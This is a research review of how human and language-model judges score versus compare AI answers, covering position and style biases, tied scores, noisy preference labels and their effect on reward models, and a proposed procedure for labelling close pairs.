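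In the notice-or-guess model, if comparing lowers q, the chance of ordering the answers correctly after missing the flaw, judges who compare have to notice more flaws to make up for it. Suppose judges who score separately notice 10% of flaws and otherwise order the answers at random, so they are right 55% of the time. To do equally well, judges who compare have to notice 25% of flaws if comparing lowers q to 0.4, and 36% if it lowers q to 0.3.

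Style may sway people's scores more easily. In the experiments by Hosking and colleagues, assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with overall scores from 1 to 5, although this could partly be because better answers sound more assertive. The format can also change what judges pay attention to. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that scoring answers one at a time and judging the same answers side by side led to different verdicts in 58% of 500 comparisons.

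None of the human experiments shows which format raises d more. Findeis and colleagues had people compare answers, Wen and colleagues had them judge single outputs, and Hosking and colleagues had them mark errors with two answers on the screen. In the last study, people who had first gone through the list of errors gave overall scores that depended more on those errors. A checklist can therefore make judges give more weight to the errors they find, but the result doesn't show that they find more errors. A fair test would give the same planted errors and the same amount of time to people who check each claim and people who compare answers.

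### Helping people check facts

An AI assistant could do some of the searching, but judges may then repeat its mistakes. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several kinds of help for people checking whether sentences were true. When people saw the assistant's verdict with its confidence, or with its evidence and reasoning, they tended to trust it too much and did worse on the sentences it had got wrong. Evidence without a verdict and a plain list of search results did not have this effect.

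Search results did not help when the assistant was right either, nor did a debate between two sides. People may have ignored them. The other kinds of help were more useful on those sentences, but none brought people to 100%.

In the notice-or-guess model, a good assistant raises d, but a wrong verdict can push q well below 0.5 for everyone who sees it. A hundred judges using the same assistant are then much less independent than they seem. If the assistant shows them the evidence and leaves the verdict to them, they lose some accuracy when it is right, but their errors stay more independent, so a vote can still correct them.

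## Language models scoring and comparing the same answers

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about what happens when LLM judges compare answers instead of scoring them. In one, comparing the answers revealed real differences that the judge's scores did not show. In the other, judges picked winners between answers they had scored almost equally, and often picked a different winner when asked again.

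### Ties that hide a difference

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Eddie Landesberg had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of answers to questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. GPT-5 scored each answer separately from 0 to 100. It also compared the two answers in each pair and could call a tie. Landesberg counted a choice as right if it agreed with the reference scores that came with the answers.

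| Method | Ties | Right when it chose | Right, counting ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | 59.8% | 75.2% | 60.5% |
| Comparing | 3.9% | 81.1% | 80.6% |

Most of the advantage of comparing came from ties. In 3,662 pairs, GPT-5 gave both answers the same score although their reference scores differed. When it compared the answers instead, it picked a winner in 97.9% of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy rose from 66.3% for small differences in reference score to 94.1% for large ones. GPT-5 could choose from 101 scores but used only about 20, so answers of slightly different quality often got the same score.

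### Winners between nearly equal scores

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) tested two smaller OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, on 29 tasks with two good answers each. Each model compared every pair 50 times and scored every answer 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10. The scores of two answers to the same task differed by an average of only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini.

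The judges still named winners, but on average 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair differed from its most common verdict on that pair. On about three tasks in ten, the verdict never changed. On eight of the 29 tasks, more than 20% of each judge's verdicts differed from the most common one. Coding, writing and reasoning tasks tended to produce the least stable verdicts.

The scores don't show that the answers were equal, although Yagubyan concludes that comparing answers can produce a winner where no difference exists. The test behind this conclusion checked only whether one model's answers scored higher than the other's overall across the 29 tasks. A judge could score the first model clearly higher on half of the tasks and the second clearly higher on the rest, and the test would find no difference.

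A single score varied by about 0.6 points from one run to the next, so the gap between two averages of 50 scores had a standard error of about 0.12. If the judges had rated the two answers in every pair equally apart from this random variation, the average gap would have been about 0.1. The actual gaps were two to four times as large, so at least some of the choices of winner probably reflected small differences that also appeared in the scores.

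### Why both results can hold

Suppose a judge's impressions of two answers are worth 83 and 86 points, and the judge rounds scores to the nearest five. Both answers score 85, but the judge can still detect the three-point difference when comparing them. If both impressions are worth exactly 85 and the judge avoids calling a tie, chance, the order of the answers or a preference for one style will decide the winner. In both cases the scores tie and the judge picks a winner, so a single verdict doesn't show whether the judge's impressions differed.

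Landesberg's data contain both cases. GPT-5's scores tied on about 4,190 pairs. The reference scores differed in 3,662 of these and were equal in the other 520 or so. When GPT-5 compared answers instead, it called only about 270 ties in the whole experiment, and nearly 80 of those were among the 3,662. That leaves at most about 200 ties for the 520 equal pairs, so GPT-5 must have named a winner in at least about three-fifths of them, although it could have called a tie.

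In that experiment, pairs with a hidden difference outnumbered equal pairs by seven to one, so choosing a winner was advantageous overall. It would be less advantageous for answers selected because they were alike.

### Repeating the judgement and swapping the order

An organiser can learn more by asking for the same comparison several times and showing the answers in both orders. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, add a term for position to the Bradley–Terry model. If g is A's advantage over B and b is the judge's preference for whichever answer comes first, both in logits, then

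log-odds that A wins when shown first = g + b

log-odds that A wins when shown second = g − b

The log-odds of a win rate p are ln(p / (1 − p)). g is half the sum of the two log-odds, and b is half their difference.

| A's wins when first | A's wins when second | Advantage g | Position effect b | What decides the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 88% | 2.5 | 0.5 | Mostly the answers |
| 88% | 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 | The answers and the order |
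| 88% | 12% | 0 | 2.0 | The order |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | Chance |

One judgement in each order is a weak test, because a judge that picks at random chooses the same answer both times half the time. With three judgements in each order, all six agree by chance only 3% of the time.

In Yagubyan's data, a single verdict matched the majority of all 50 verdicts in 86.6% of cases, and reaching 95% took 11 verdicts. For the 15 least stable tasks, reaching even 90% took 15. These figures show how many verdicts it takes to match a judge's own majority, which may still be wrong.

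Repeating a judgement also reveals less when the judge runs at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output. At this setting, changed verdicts fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The steadier verdicts were not necessarily more accurate, because the judges had no better evidence about the answers.

In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how swapping the order of two passages affects a model's choice between them. Four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, picked the passage more relevant to a search query, once in each order, with no ties allowed. Their choice changed with the order on 24% to 45% of pairs. When they chose the same passage both times, they were right in 85% to 93% of cases.

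Contradictions were more common when the passages were closer in relevance, which makes them a useful warning. But they also occurred in nearly a third of the pairs that combined one of the best passages with an irrelevant one, so a contradiction doesn't prove that two passages are equal. The probability a model gave its own choice was no help, because it was above 95% in both orders for about three-quarters of the contradictory pairs.

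Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, found a similar pattern with newer judges. They used 200 school texts that teachers had compared for readability and 200 student essays with human scores. When the order of the two texts was swapped, GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict on 96% of the school-text pairs with the largest gaps and 66% of those with the smallest. For essays, the figures were 84% and 62%.

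Brocai and Becker argue that the Bradley–Terry model predicts these reversals and that the reversals do little harm to a ranking of varied texts. The verdicts of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, stayed the same on only 22% of school-text pairs, yet its ranking agreed with the teachers' almost as well as GPT-5.4-nano's did (0.68 against 0.69). This offers little reassurance when all the answers are nearly equal, because every pair is then close.

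The reversals were also partly systematic. When GPT-5.4-mini reversed its judgement, it favoured the first text in 97% of cases with school texts but only 3% with essays. A correction for position bias based on one kind of text could therefore worsen the bias on another.

The effect of position can also be confused with the effect of authorship. In Yagubyan's study, GPT-4o-mini mostly preferred response A on 21 of the 29 tasks, which Yagubyan interprets as a preference for the first position. But GPT-4o-mini had written every response A, even though the order was meant to be random. Yagubyan acknowledges that the judge may partly have preferred its own model's answers.

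Researchers handle contradictory verdicts in different ways. *Before the Action* (2026), a test of how well models generate hypotheses, averages the two verdicts. It uses comparisons rather than scores partly because scores bunch near the top of the scale. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) counts contradictory pairs as ties. It found that the exact ranking of the systems it tested depended on the judging procedure, while the broad tiers stayed the same.

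### Biases that survive repetition and swapping

A judge biased towards long answers will prefer the longer one in either order. Xu and colleagues show that comparisons alone can't separate this bias from real quality. Suppose long answers have a one-logit advantage over short ones. They may be better by one logit, or the judge may give them a one-logit bonus for length. Both explanations predict the same results for every pair. The researchers confirmed with real judges that collecting more comparisons, up to 26 times as many, doesn't separate the two.

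In one study, researchers built answers from true and false statements and added empty but authoritative-sounding phrases to some of them. GPT-4o-mini preferred the padded answer in every pair with equal content. When Llama-3.1-8B ranked 30 answers, only half of its top five were among the five fully correct ones. A correction that assumed length and quality were unrelated raised this to 82%, but it makes the ranking worse when longer answers are better. An organiser can avoid the assumption by having the same content written at two lengths to measure the effect of length directly, or can test the assumption on a few answers of known quality.

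Comparing answers directly may also strengthen such biases. In the experiment by Tripathi and colleagues, restyling the rejected answer flipped direct choices about four times as often as it flipped the order of separate scores. The judges were two Llama 3 and two Qwen 2.5 models. Larger models were no more resistant, with flips in 38% of comparisons for the larger Llama model and 33% for the smaller one. When two answers followed their instructions equally well, the judges called a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons, although a tie was allowed and correct.

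The researchers also tested the judges on pairs in which one answer was sound and the other broke one, two or all three of its formatting instructions. Comparing and scoring both identified the better answer well when the two answers had the same style. When the researchers made the worse answer more assertive, comparing became much less accurate, especially if that answer broke only one or two instructions, while the accuracy of scoring hardly changed. This suggests that scoring is more reliable when the flaw is small and the flawed answer sounds confident.

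Some of the flips might have happened with any rewording of the answers. When Yagubyan reworded the judges' instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Landesberg's results favour comparing, since GPT-5 was right more often when comparing than when scoring, even if we ignore ties. But the answers it judged had ordinary differences in style, and nobody had rewritten the worse ones to impress it.

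Models that judge speech show the same trade-off. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, five judges, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared recordings with copies made six decibels louder and preferred the louder version 58% of the time on average. One of them had given both versions identical scores. People also preferred the louder version, 61% of the time. Wordier versions of a sentence won 71% of the judges' comparisons but only 55% of people's.

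### Ordering papers and placing them on a scale

Comparing can look better than scoring because of where the scores it produces fall on the scale. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026), GPT-4o-mini judged the abstracts of 232 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. It scored each paper from 1 to 10 and also compared papers in pairs, with each paper appearing in ten comparisons on average.

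The two methods ordered the papers about equally well. Scores correlated at 0.422 with the human reviewers' ratings, and comparisons at 0.410. But they led to different decisions. Huang and Zhou treated a score of 6 or more as a recommendation to accept. Since 97% of the model's scores fell between 6 and 8, scoring rejected only 4% of the papers that the reviewers had rated below 6, while comparing rejected 66% of them.

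Comparisons have no scale of their own, so the researchers had stretched the results to run from 1 to 10. This put many papers below 6 regardless of how well the model had judged them. Huang and Zhou then repeated the analysis on all 11,513 submissions with human ratings, and set each method's cut-off so that it rejected the same share of papers as the reviewers did. Scoring now agreed slightly better with the reviewers, with a kappa of 0.112 compared with 0.079 for comparing, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect. Both figures are very low, and rejecting every paper would have matched more of the reviewers' decisions than either method did.

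This result is compatible with Landesberg's. The 232 papers ranged from very poor to excellent, so ties between neighbouring papers had little effect on the overall order. Most of Landesberg's pairs were similar answers to the same question, where a tie can remove the only information that matters. The paper study may also underestimate how well comparing works, because it updated ratings after each comparison instead of fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all the comparisons at once.

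Even with answers to the same question, comparing doesn't always work better than scoring. Landesberg also had judges pick the best of four answers, and measured how much of the possible improvement over a random pick they achieved. GPT-5 achieved 79.8% by scoring the four answers and 68.6% by comparing all six pairs. GPT-4.1-mini achieved 26.2% by scoring and 12.3% by comparing. Comparing also used more than twice as much text. The trials were small, with 40 questions for GPT-5 and 100 for GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-5's scores had achieved only 21% on the main set of 5,000 questions, so the 79.8% may be due more to the sample than to the method.

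### Finer scales and averaged scores

A finer scale does not reduce ties if the judge keeps using the same round numbers. GPT-5 could choose from 101 scores, and when Landesberg forced its scores onto a 20-point scale, the share of tied pairs barely changed, from 65.1% to 65.2%.

Averaging several scores for the same answer breaks ties. In a trial with 500 questions and four answers to each, one round of scoring left at least two answers tied for first on 99% of questions. Averaging five rounds cut this to 29%, but the judge picked the best answer only slightly more often, 51.4% of the time instead of 48.4%. Most of the new winners were therefore little better than random picks from the tied answers. Landesberg got nearly the same gain with about eight scores per question instead of 20 by rescoring only the top two answers when they were close.

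Averaging helped more with the conference papers. Averaging five scores per paper raised the correlation with the reviewers' judgements from 0.396 to 0.482, above the 0.410 for pairwise comparison. Both methods used the same number of model calls, since each comparison covers two papers.

A judge's probabilities can also provide a finer score without repeated scoring. Before a language model writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible number, and these probabilities can be used to calculate a weighted average. An answer given a 70% probability of a 5 and 30% of a 6 averages 5.3, while one given 90% and 10% averages 5.1. If the model simply wrote a score, both answers would most likely get a 5.

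Tripathi and colleagues calculated their scores this way, but reported identical scores for most pairs of equally good answers. Exact ties between such averages should be rare, so they presumably rounded the scores, and their results don't show whether the extra precision helps. They could not use the method with GPT models, which did not provide the necessary probabilities.

Yu and colleagues' results suggest another limit of averaging scores by their probability. Their models gave the chosen relevance grade an average probability of 87% to 99%, whether the judgement was right or wrong. When nearly all the probability is on one grade, the weighted average will stay close to it, and the little probability left on other grades may not reflect quality.

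### Grading against an official answer

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) tested how consistently language models score answers when they have a rubric. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. The same six configurations then graded all the answers three times. Differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, while differences in how severely the configurations graded explained only 0.2%.

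Lin then removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions. The reliability of a single grade was 0.880 with the full rubric, 0.888 with only the official answer and 0.628 with neither. The detailed criteria therefore added almost nothing once the judges had the official answer. Without the official answer, scores also rose by about 7% of full marks. These results fit the earlier finding by Doddapaneni and colleagues that older judges caught planted errors better when they had a correct reference answer.

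The judges showed no preference for long answers or for their own model family. Claude's answers were more than twice as long as GPT's, but both averaged about 87% of full marks. A judge that checks an answer against an official one may rely less on style.

The high reliability came from answers that differed clearly in quality. On six questions for which the exam board had published no rubric, reliability was only 0.466. The judges disagreed about individual answers no more than on most other questions, but they gave all the answers to a question nearly the same score. Essays were especially hard to separate. Even with a 26-level rubric, the average scores of the six essays on a question differed by no more than 4% of full marks. Lin had no human marks to show whether the essays were equally good, and did not compare them with each other, which might have revealed differences that the scores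 missed.

### Whether newer judges behave alike

Much of the evidence against pairwise comparison comes from small or older judges, such as GPT-4o-mini and the Llama and Qwen models. Xu and colleagues tested fifteen judges, up to Claude Opus 4.8, and found that the preference for padded answers was strong in cheap models and absent in the most capable ones. The order of the answers still affects some newer judges, as GPT-5.4-mini's reversals show, but that model is also small.

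Scoring may have improved as well. Landesberg had five more judges score four answers to each of the same 500 questions. Llama 3.3 70B achieved 19% of the possible improvement over a random pick, Gemini 2.5 Flash 24%, GPT-4.1-mini 44%, Claude Sonnet 4 48% and GPT-5.2 69%. Comparing adds less when a judge's scores already separate similar answers, but Landesberg did not test how much better GPT-5.2 would have done by comparing.

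With a rubric, the choice of judge mattered very little. Lin had two more powerful models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, grade the same exam answers. Their scores matched the cheaper judges' consensus about as closely as those judges' own scores did.

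## Collecting preferences on subtly flawed answers

When developers use people's choices as preference data, a model trained on them can learn the judges' mistakes. Large developers now disclose little about how they collect this data. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), they virtually stopped reporting their annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022. Most documented examples therefore come from open research, which uses several formats:

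- Some projects force a choice. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 annotators read two long reports in full and picked the one that better met the user's need as a whole.
- Others allow a tie. Annotators for *TaP* (2025) answered "A wins", "B wins" or "tie", and agreed with each other on nearly 80% of 300 samples.
- Some ask how strong the preference is. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people could call either answer much better or slightly better, or the two about the same.
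- Some let judges reject both answers. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) offered "both bad / cannot judge" as well as a tie, and showed annotators a correct reference answer.
- Some add separate ratings. The team behind *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, collected both rankings and scores from 1 to 5 for single answers.

Instructions to annotators differ as much as the formats. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) asked 3,603 people in five countries to follow their own opinion rather than a rubric. This suits a study of how tastes vary, but it gives participants no reason to check details such as dates. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, required annotators to use a search engine when a pair needed fact-checking and to have a language model run any code. They preferred comparisons to scores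 because they could not hold people and language models to the same scoring standard.

In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026), three senior scholars compared answers from versions of a small model trained to follow Islamic ethical and legal traditions. They could pick a winner, call a tie or say that both answers failed. For the two most similar versions, one won 28.0% of judgements and the other 20.9%. The scholars called a tie in 36.4% and said that both failed in 14.7%, so a forced choice would have recorded a false preference in half of the judgements. But they used "both fail" at very different rates, so including that option makes comparisons depend again on how strict each judge is. Their agreement on individual prompts was barely above chance, with a kappa of 0.036.

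The same project built its training data from absolute judgements. Experts labelled each answer great, acceptable or unacceptable, and the researchers paired satisfactory answers with unacceptable ones. This avoids close calls, but it also means the data contains no comparisons between an acceptable answer with a small error and an acceptable answer without one.

### What wrong labels teach a reward model

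The gap between the scores that a reward model gives two answers is called the margin. Training with the Bradley–Terry loss adjusts the margin m to make the judges' choices as probable as possible. If a share p of the labels favours the sound answer, the average loss is

loss = −p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(m))

where σ(m) is the sound answer's chance of winning under the Bradley–Terry formula when the gap is m. The loss is lowest when that chance equals p, which gives

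m = log(p / (1 − p))

| Labels favouring the sound answer | Margin the model learns |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 75% | 1.10 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 46% | −0.16 |

A model trained on labels that are right 60% of the time learns a weak preference for the better answer. If a tenth of judges notice a flaw and the rest lean towards the flawed answer, the labels can be right only 46% of the time, and the model learns to prefer the flawed answer. Collecting more labels of the same kind brings the model's preference closer to −0.16, the log-odds of 46%.

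In practice, a model rarely sees many labels for one pair. It learns from many pairs with similar flaws, so p is the share of correct labels across all of them. Judges might be right 60% of the time about wrong dates and 46% of the time about confident but false explanations. If the two flaws were equally common, overall accuracy would be about 53%, which would hide that the model was learning to prefer the false explanations.

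Published estimates suggest that accuracy near 60% is realistic. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human choices released by Anthropic, are noisy. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) shows that the share of correct labels depends on the annotators' ability and the differences between the answers, and gives an example in which it is 67.5%. Some of this noise is legitimate disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* traces conflicting labels to vague questions, differences in style, refusals and errors. It finds that standard reward models fail to distinguish preferences that all annotators share from those that only a majority hold.

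Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on HH-RLHF after reversing some of the labels. Reversing 16% of the labels halved the average margin for a small model, while a larger model's margin halved at 33%. For weak preferences, the formula predicts that random reversals halve the margin at 25%, between the two results. Accuracy on test pairs, the usual check, showed little of the damage, falling by only 0.9 percentage points for the small model when 10% of labels were reversed.

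As the share of reversed labels increased to 30%, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 to 0.29. A reward model may therefore rely more on surface features when its labels contain less information about quality.

Wu also reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins. The small model then changed its preference on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when Wu reversed the labels on the pairs with the largest margins. Reversing a random half of all labels, which leaves no signal, changed 44%. This is an extreme test, because real judges don't get every close pair wrong, but it suggests that an average error rate is a poor guide to the harm when errors fall mainly on close pairs.

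Graded labels may limit the damage. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on the strength of each preference and found that they were less confident when the preference was subtle. The judgements collected for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* give some idea of how reliable weak preferences are. Ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They favoured the same answer again in 34 of the 46 cases (74%) where they had called it much better, and in 17 of the 29 (59%) where they had called it slightly better.

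The researchers then kept only the strong preferences, which left 291 of the 673 judgements that had named a winner. This may have discarded useful data. People repeated their choice 59% of the time for slight preferences and 74% of the time for strong ones. If a person's two answers vary independently around a stable preference, each answer matches that preference about 71% of the time when it is slight and about 85% when it is strong. By the margin formula, a slight preference should then get about half the margin of a strong one. The difference between 59% and 74% is uncertain, though, at only 1.4 standard errors.

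### Ratings and choices that conflict

Developers could avoid close choices by collecting ratings and inferring preferences from them, but ratings and direct choices often give different results. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover collected both for 500 pairs of answers. They averaged three people's ratings of each answer, took the majority of three people's choices for each pair, and allowed ties in both.

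The two formats gave different verdicts on 59% of pairs, according to the study's table (the text gives 58%, apparently because it swaps the figures for people and GPT-3.5). Most of these conflicts were mild. On 45% of pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The formats produced opposite winners on only 14%.

Thirteen people rated answers and a different 13 chose between them, so ordinary disagreement between people also explains some of the conflict, and perhaps most of it. If a tie in only one format counts as half an agreement, ratings and choices agreed 63% of the time. By the same measure, one chooser agreed with the majority of three others 62.7% of the time. Two sets of combined verdicts should agree more closely than one person does with a majority, so the format probably had some effect, but a much smaller one than the 59% figure suggests.

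GPT-3.5 also did both tasks, and its two verdicts differed on 58% of 42,000 pairs. Again, most of the differences involved a tie, and only 9% were reversals. For both people and GPT-3.5, the two verdicts differed more often when the ratings were close.

The choice of format also affected the reward models trained on GPT-3.5's feedback. Bansal and colleagues used each reward model to pick the best of 64 answers, then had people judge the picks against answers from an older OpenAI model. When people chose between answers, the model trained on choices won 45.1% of the time and the model trained on ratings won 39.2%, compared with 33.9% for answers picked at random. When people rated the answers, the two reward models improved on random picks by similar amounts, 4.3 and 5.0 points. A developer who uses the same format to collect preferences and to evaluate the results may therefore overestimate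 how much the reward model improves answers. The model trained on choices was also trained on nearly twice as many judgements.

### Comparisons for order and ratings for level

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the same people use both formats. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting, five for each of three types of painting, judged 150 works on five qualities such as composition and brush technique. They first rated every painting of their type from 1 to 5. Two days later, they compared half of all possible pairs of the same paintings.

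The experts' direct comparisons were more consistent than their ratings. Their kappa was 0.37 for direct comparisons and 0.31 when the researchers turned the ratings into choices on the same pairs. The experts had already seen every painting once before they started comparing, which may have made their comparisons more consistent. They were judging beauty, so the study measures agreement, not accuracy.

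Comparing took about 108 hours in total, while rating took 7. The ranking from one expert's comparisons correlated at 0.86 with the ranking from all five experts' comparisons. The average ratings of three experts correlated at 0.91 with those of all five, and took about a fifth as long to collect as one expert's comparisons. Using three of the five experts instead of one raises the correlation, but the result doesn't support using comparisons when time is short.

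Zhao and colleagues combined pairwise comparisons with absolute ratings. They used the comparisons to order the paintings and anchored the scale with a few paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on. Two ways of fitting the comparisons gave scores that differed by an average of 0.28 points on the five-point scale without these anchors and 0.16 points with them.

Raters need to judge each AI answer on its own as well as rank it against others, because the better of two answers may still be too flawed to use. A pass or fail for each answer might be enough to identify unusable ones, and would require much less precision than a full scale.

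### Preferences that people may not hold

A forced choice always produces a label, even when the judge has no preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many labels are given without a preference. They draw on survey research, where people often answer questions on which they have no opinion and adding an "I don't know" option greatly changes the results.

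Their own evidence comes from ratings. In one dataset, a person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In another, a person rated one request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 for harmfulness and a differently worded request for much the same thing 0. These are extreme cases, but 17% of ratings for prompts with equivalent meanings differed by more than 30 points. The errors didn't cancel out, because less consistent people tended to rate content as less harmful. Removing those people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

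People who rate inconsistently may still have real preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete answers can be easier than giving an opinion in the abstract, and that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth learning from. They respond to the objection that better statistical models could account for the inconsistency by arguing that such models would treat missing and unstable preferences as the same kind of noise, even though a missing preference contains no information about what people value.

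In Wu's study, fifty people each compared 20 pairs of short AI answers and explained some of their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. People failed to object in 91% of these cases, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected answer. The page showed only one of the two answers, and some people may have noticed the swap without mentioning it. Even so, the result casts doubt on the common practice of checking a label by asking for a reason afterwards.

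An answer with a factual error is worse than one without it, even if the judge has no preference. Making unsure judges choose is useful if they guess right more than half the time, as they did when comparing pictures of dots, but harmful if a confident style draws them to the wrong answer. To find out which applies, a project can allow ties, ask judges who choose a tie which answer they would pick if they had to, and check those guesses on pairs with a known error.

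### A design for two close answers

Suppose that two answers about the Leaning Tower of Pisa are equally well written and either might contain an error. The evidence suggests the following procedure:

1. Mix in some pairs with a planted error and some with only a harmless change, without telling the judges which they are.
2. Show both answers side by side and have the judge mark errors in each, looking up any claim on which they conflict.
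3. Ask which answer is better and by how much. Allow a tie, but record which way the judge leans.
4. Have the judge pass or fail each answer against a written standard, with examples from both sides of the line.

If one answer gives the tower nine storeys and the other eight, step 2 should expose the conflict. A second person checks the marked error. If they confirm it, the other answer wins, no matter how many judges preferred the flawed one. If both answers wrongly say nine and a judge notices, both fail and the pair is a tie. A tie has no winner to learn from, but the developer can correct one answer and pair it with a flawed one, much as Sencar and colleagues paired expert-written answers with rejected ones.

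The planted pairs show whether the panel's votes can be trusted. Suppose judges mark the planted error in 18 of 60 judgements and pick the sound answer in 17 of the other 42. They notice about 30% of errors, and when they miss one, they choose the sound answer only about 40% of the time. In the notice-or-guess model, judges who guess this way have to notice more than 17% of errors for a majority vote to help. The 95% range for this panel's notice rate is about 18% to 42%, so the low end is barely above that threshold, and the 40% estimate is even less certain. The planted pairs can also supply clean labels for training. *CleanRM* (2026) uses a small number of clean labels to correct a reward model trained on noisy ones.

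The steps have different amounts of evidence behind them.

| Step | Tested on AI output | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Planting errors | Measures how often judges choose correctly | That natural errors are as easy to notice as planted ones |
| Marking errors side by side | Makes professional translators agree more, though they mark fewer errors in total | That it helps with general answers, especially long ones |
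| Recording strength and ties | Strong preferences seem more stable, in 75 repeated judgements | That unsure judges' guesses are useful, which comes from pictures of dots |
| Passing or failing each answer | Experts use "both fail" often, but at different rates | That a few agreed examples will align their standards, which comes from exams and paintings |

None of these studies tested the whole sequence. Long answers are the greatest worry, because side-by-side marking lost its advantage on the longest Chinese–English passages, which averaged only 53 words. It may be safer to check each long answer claim by claim before showing the two together.

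### How to spend 660 judgements

A project with a fixed budget can label many pairs once or fewer pairs several times. If each judgement is right 60% of the time and errors are independent, 660 judgements give these results:

| Plan | Majority right | Pairs labelled correctly | Pairs labelled wrongly | Rough value for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 660 pairs, once each | 60% | 396 | 264 | 26 |
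| 220 pairs, three times each | 65% | 143 | 77 | 19 |
| 60 pairs, eleven times each | 75% | 45 | 15 | 15 |

The last column is the number of pairs multiplied by (2a − 1)², where a is the accuracy of the label. This approximates the number of error-free labels that would give a reward model as much information about a small difference. Spreading votes over more pairs is better for training, even though it produces the most wrong labels, because errors can average out across similar pairs and the data covers more kinds of question. Keeping every vote instead of only the majority verdict would reduce the loss from repetition, but the data would still cover fewer questions.

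Collecting repeated judgements of each pair is better when individual verdicts matter, as in a test set or a set of anchor examples. It also makes sense when pairs are expensive to produce, or when the project needs to know which questions people disagree on. Even with eleven judgements per pair, a quarter of the verdicts are still wrong, so a test set needs many more judgements or more accurate ones.

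The 75% also depends on every pair being equally hard. If judges are right 80% of the time on half the pairs and 40% on the rest, their average is still 60%, but majorities of three and of eleven are both right only about 62% of the time.

A compromise is to label every pair once, then collect more labels only for the doubtful ones. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) describes this rule for labelling images. For preferences, the doubtful pairs could be those with a tie, a slight preference or an unconfirmed error mark. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) found that pairs with small predicted margins were the most useful to label, but it used a simulated judge and did not account for such pairs being harder for people to judge.

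A project can also buy better judgements instead of more of them. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) compared good labels at $1 each with weak ones at 10 cents on five question-answering tasks. Buying only weak labels worked best with budgets of $64 or less, a mixture worked best from there up to $1,024, and buying only good labels worked best above that.

For close pairs, the value formula favours careful checking. Raising accuracy from 60% to 80% multiplies the value of each label by nine, so a fact-check that achieves this is worth up to nine times the cost of a quick choice. If it takes five times as long, the same budget buys 132 checked pairs instead of 660 unchecked ones. The checked pairs have a total training value of about 48, compared with 26 for the unchecked ones.
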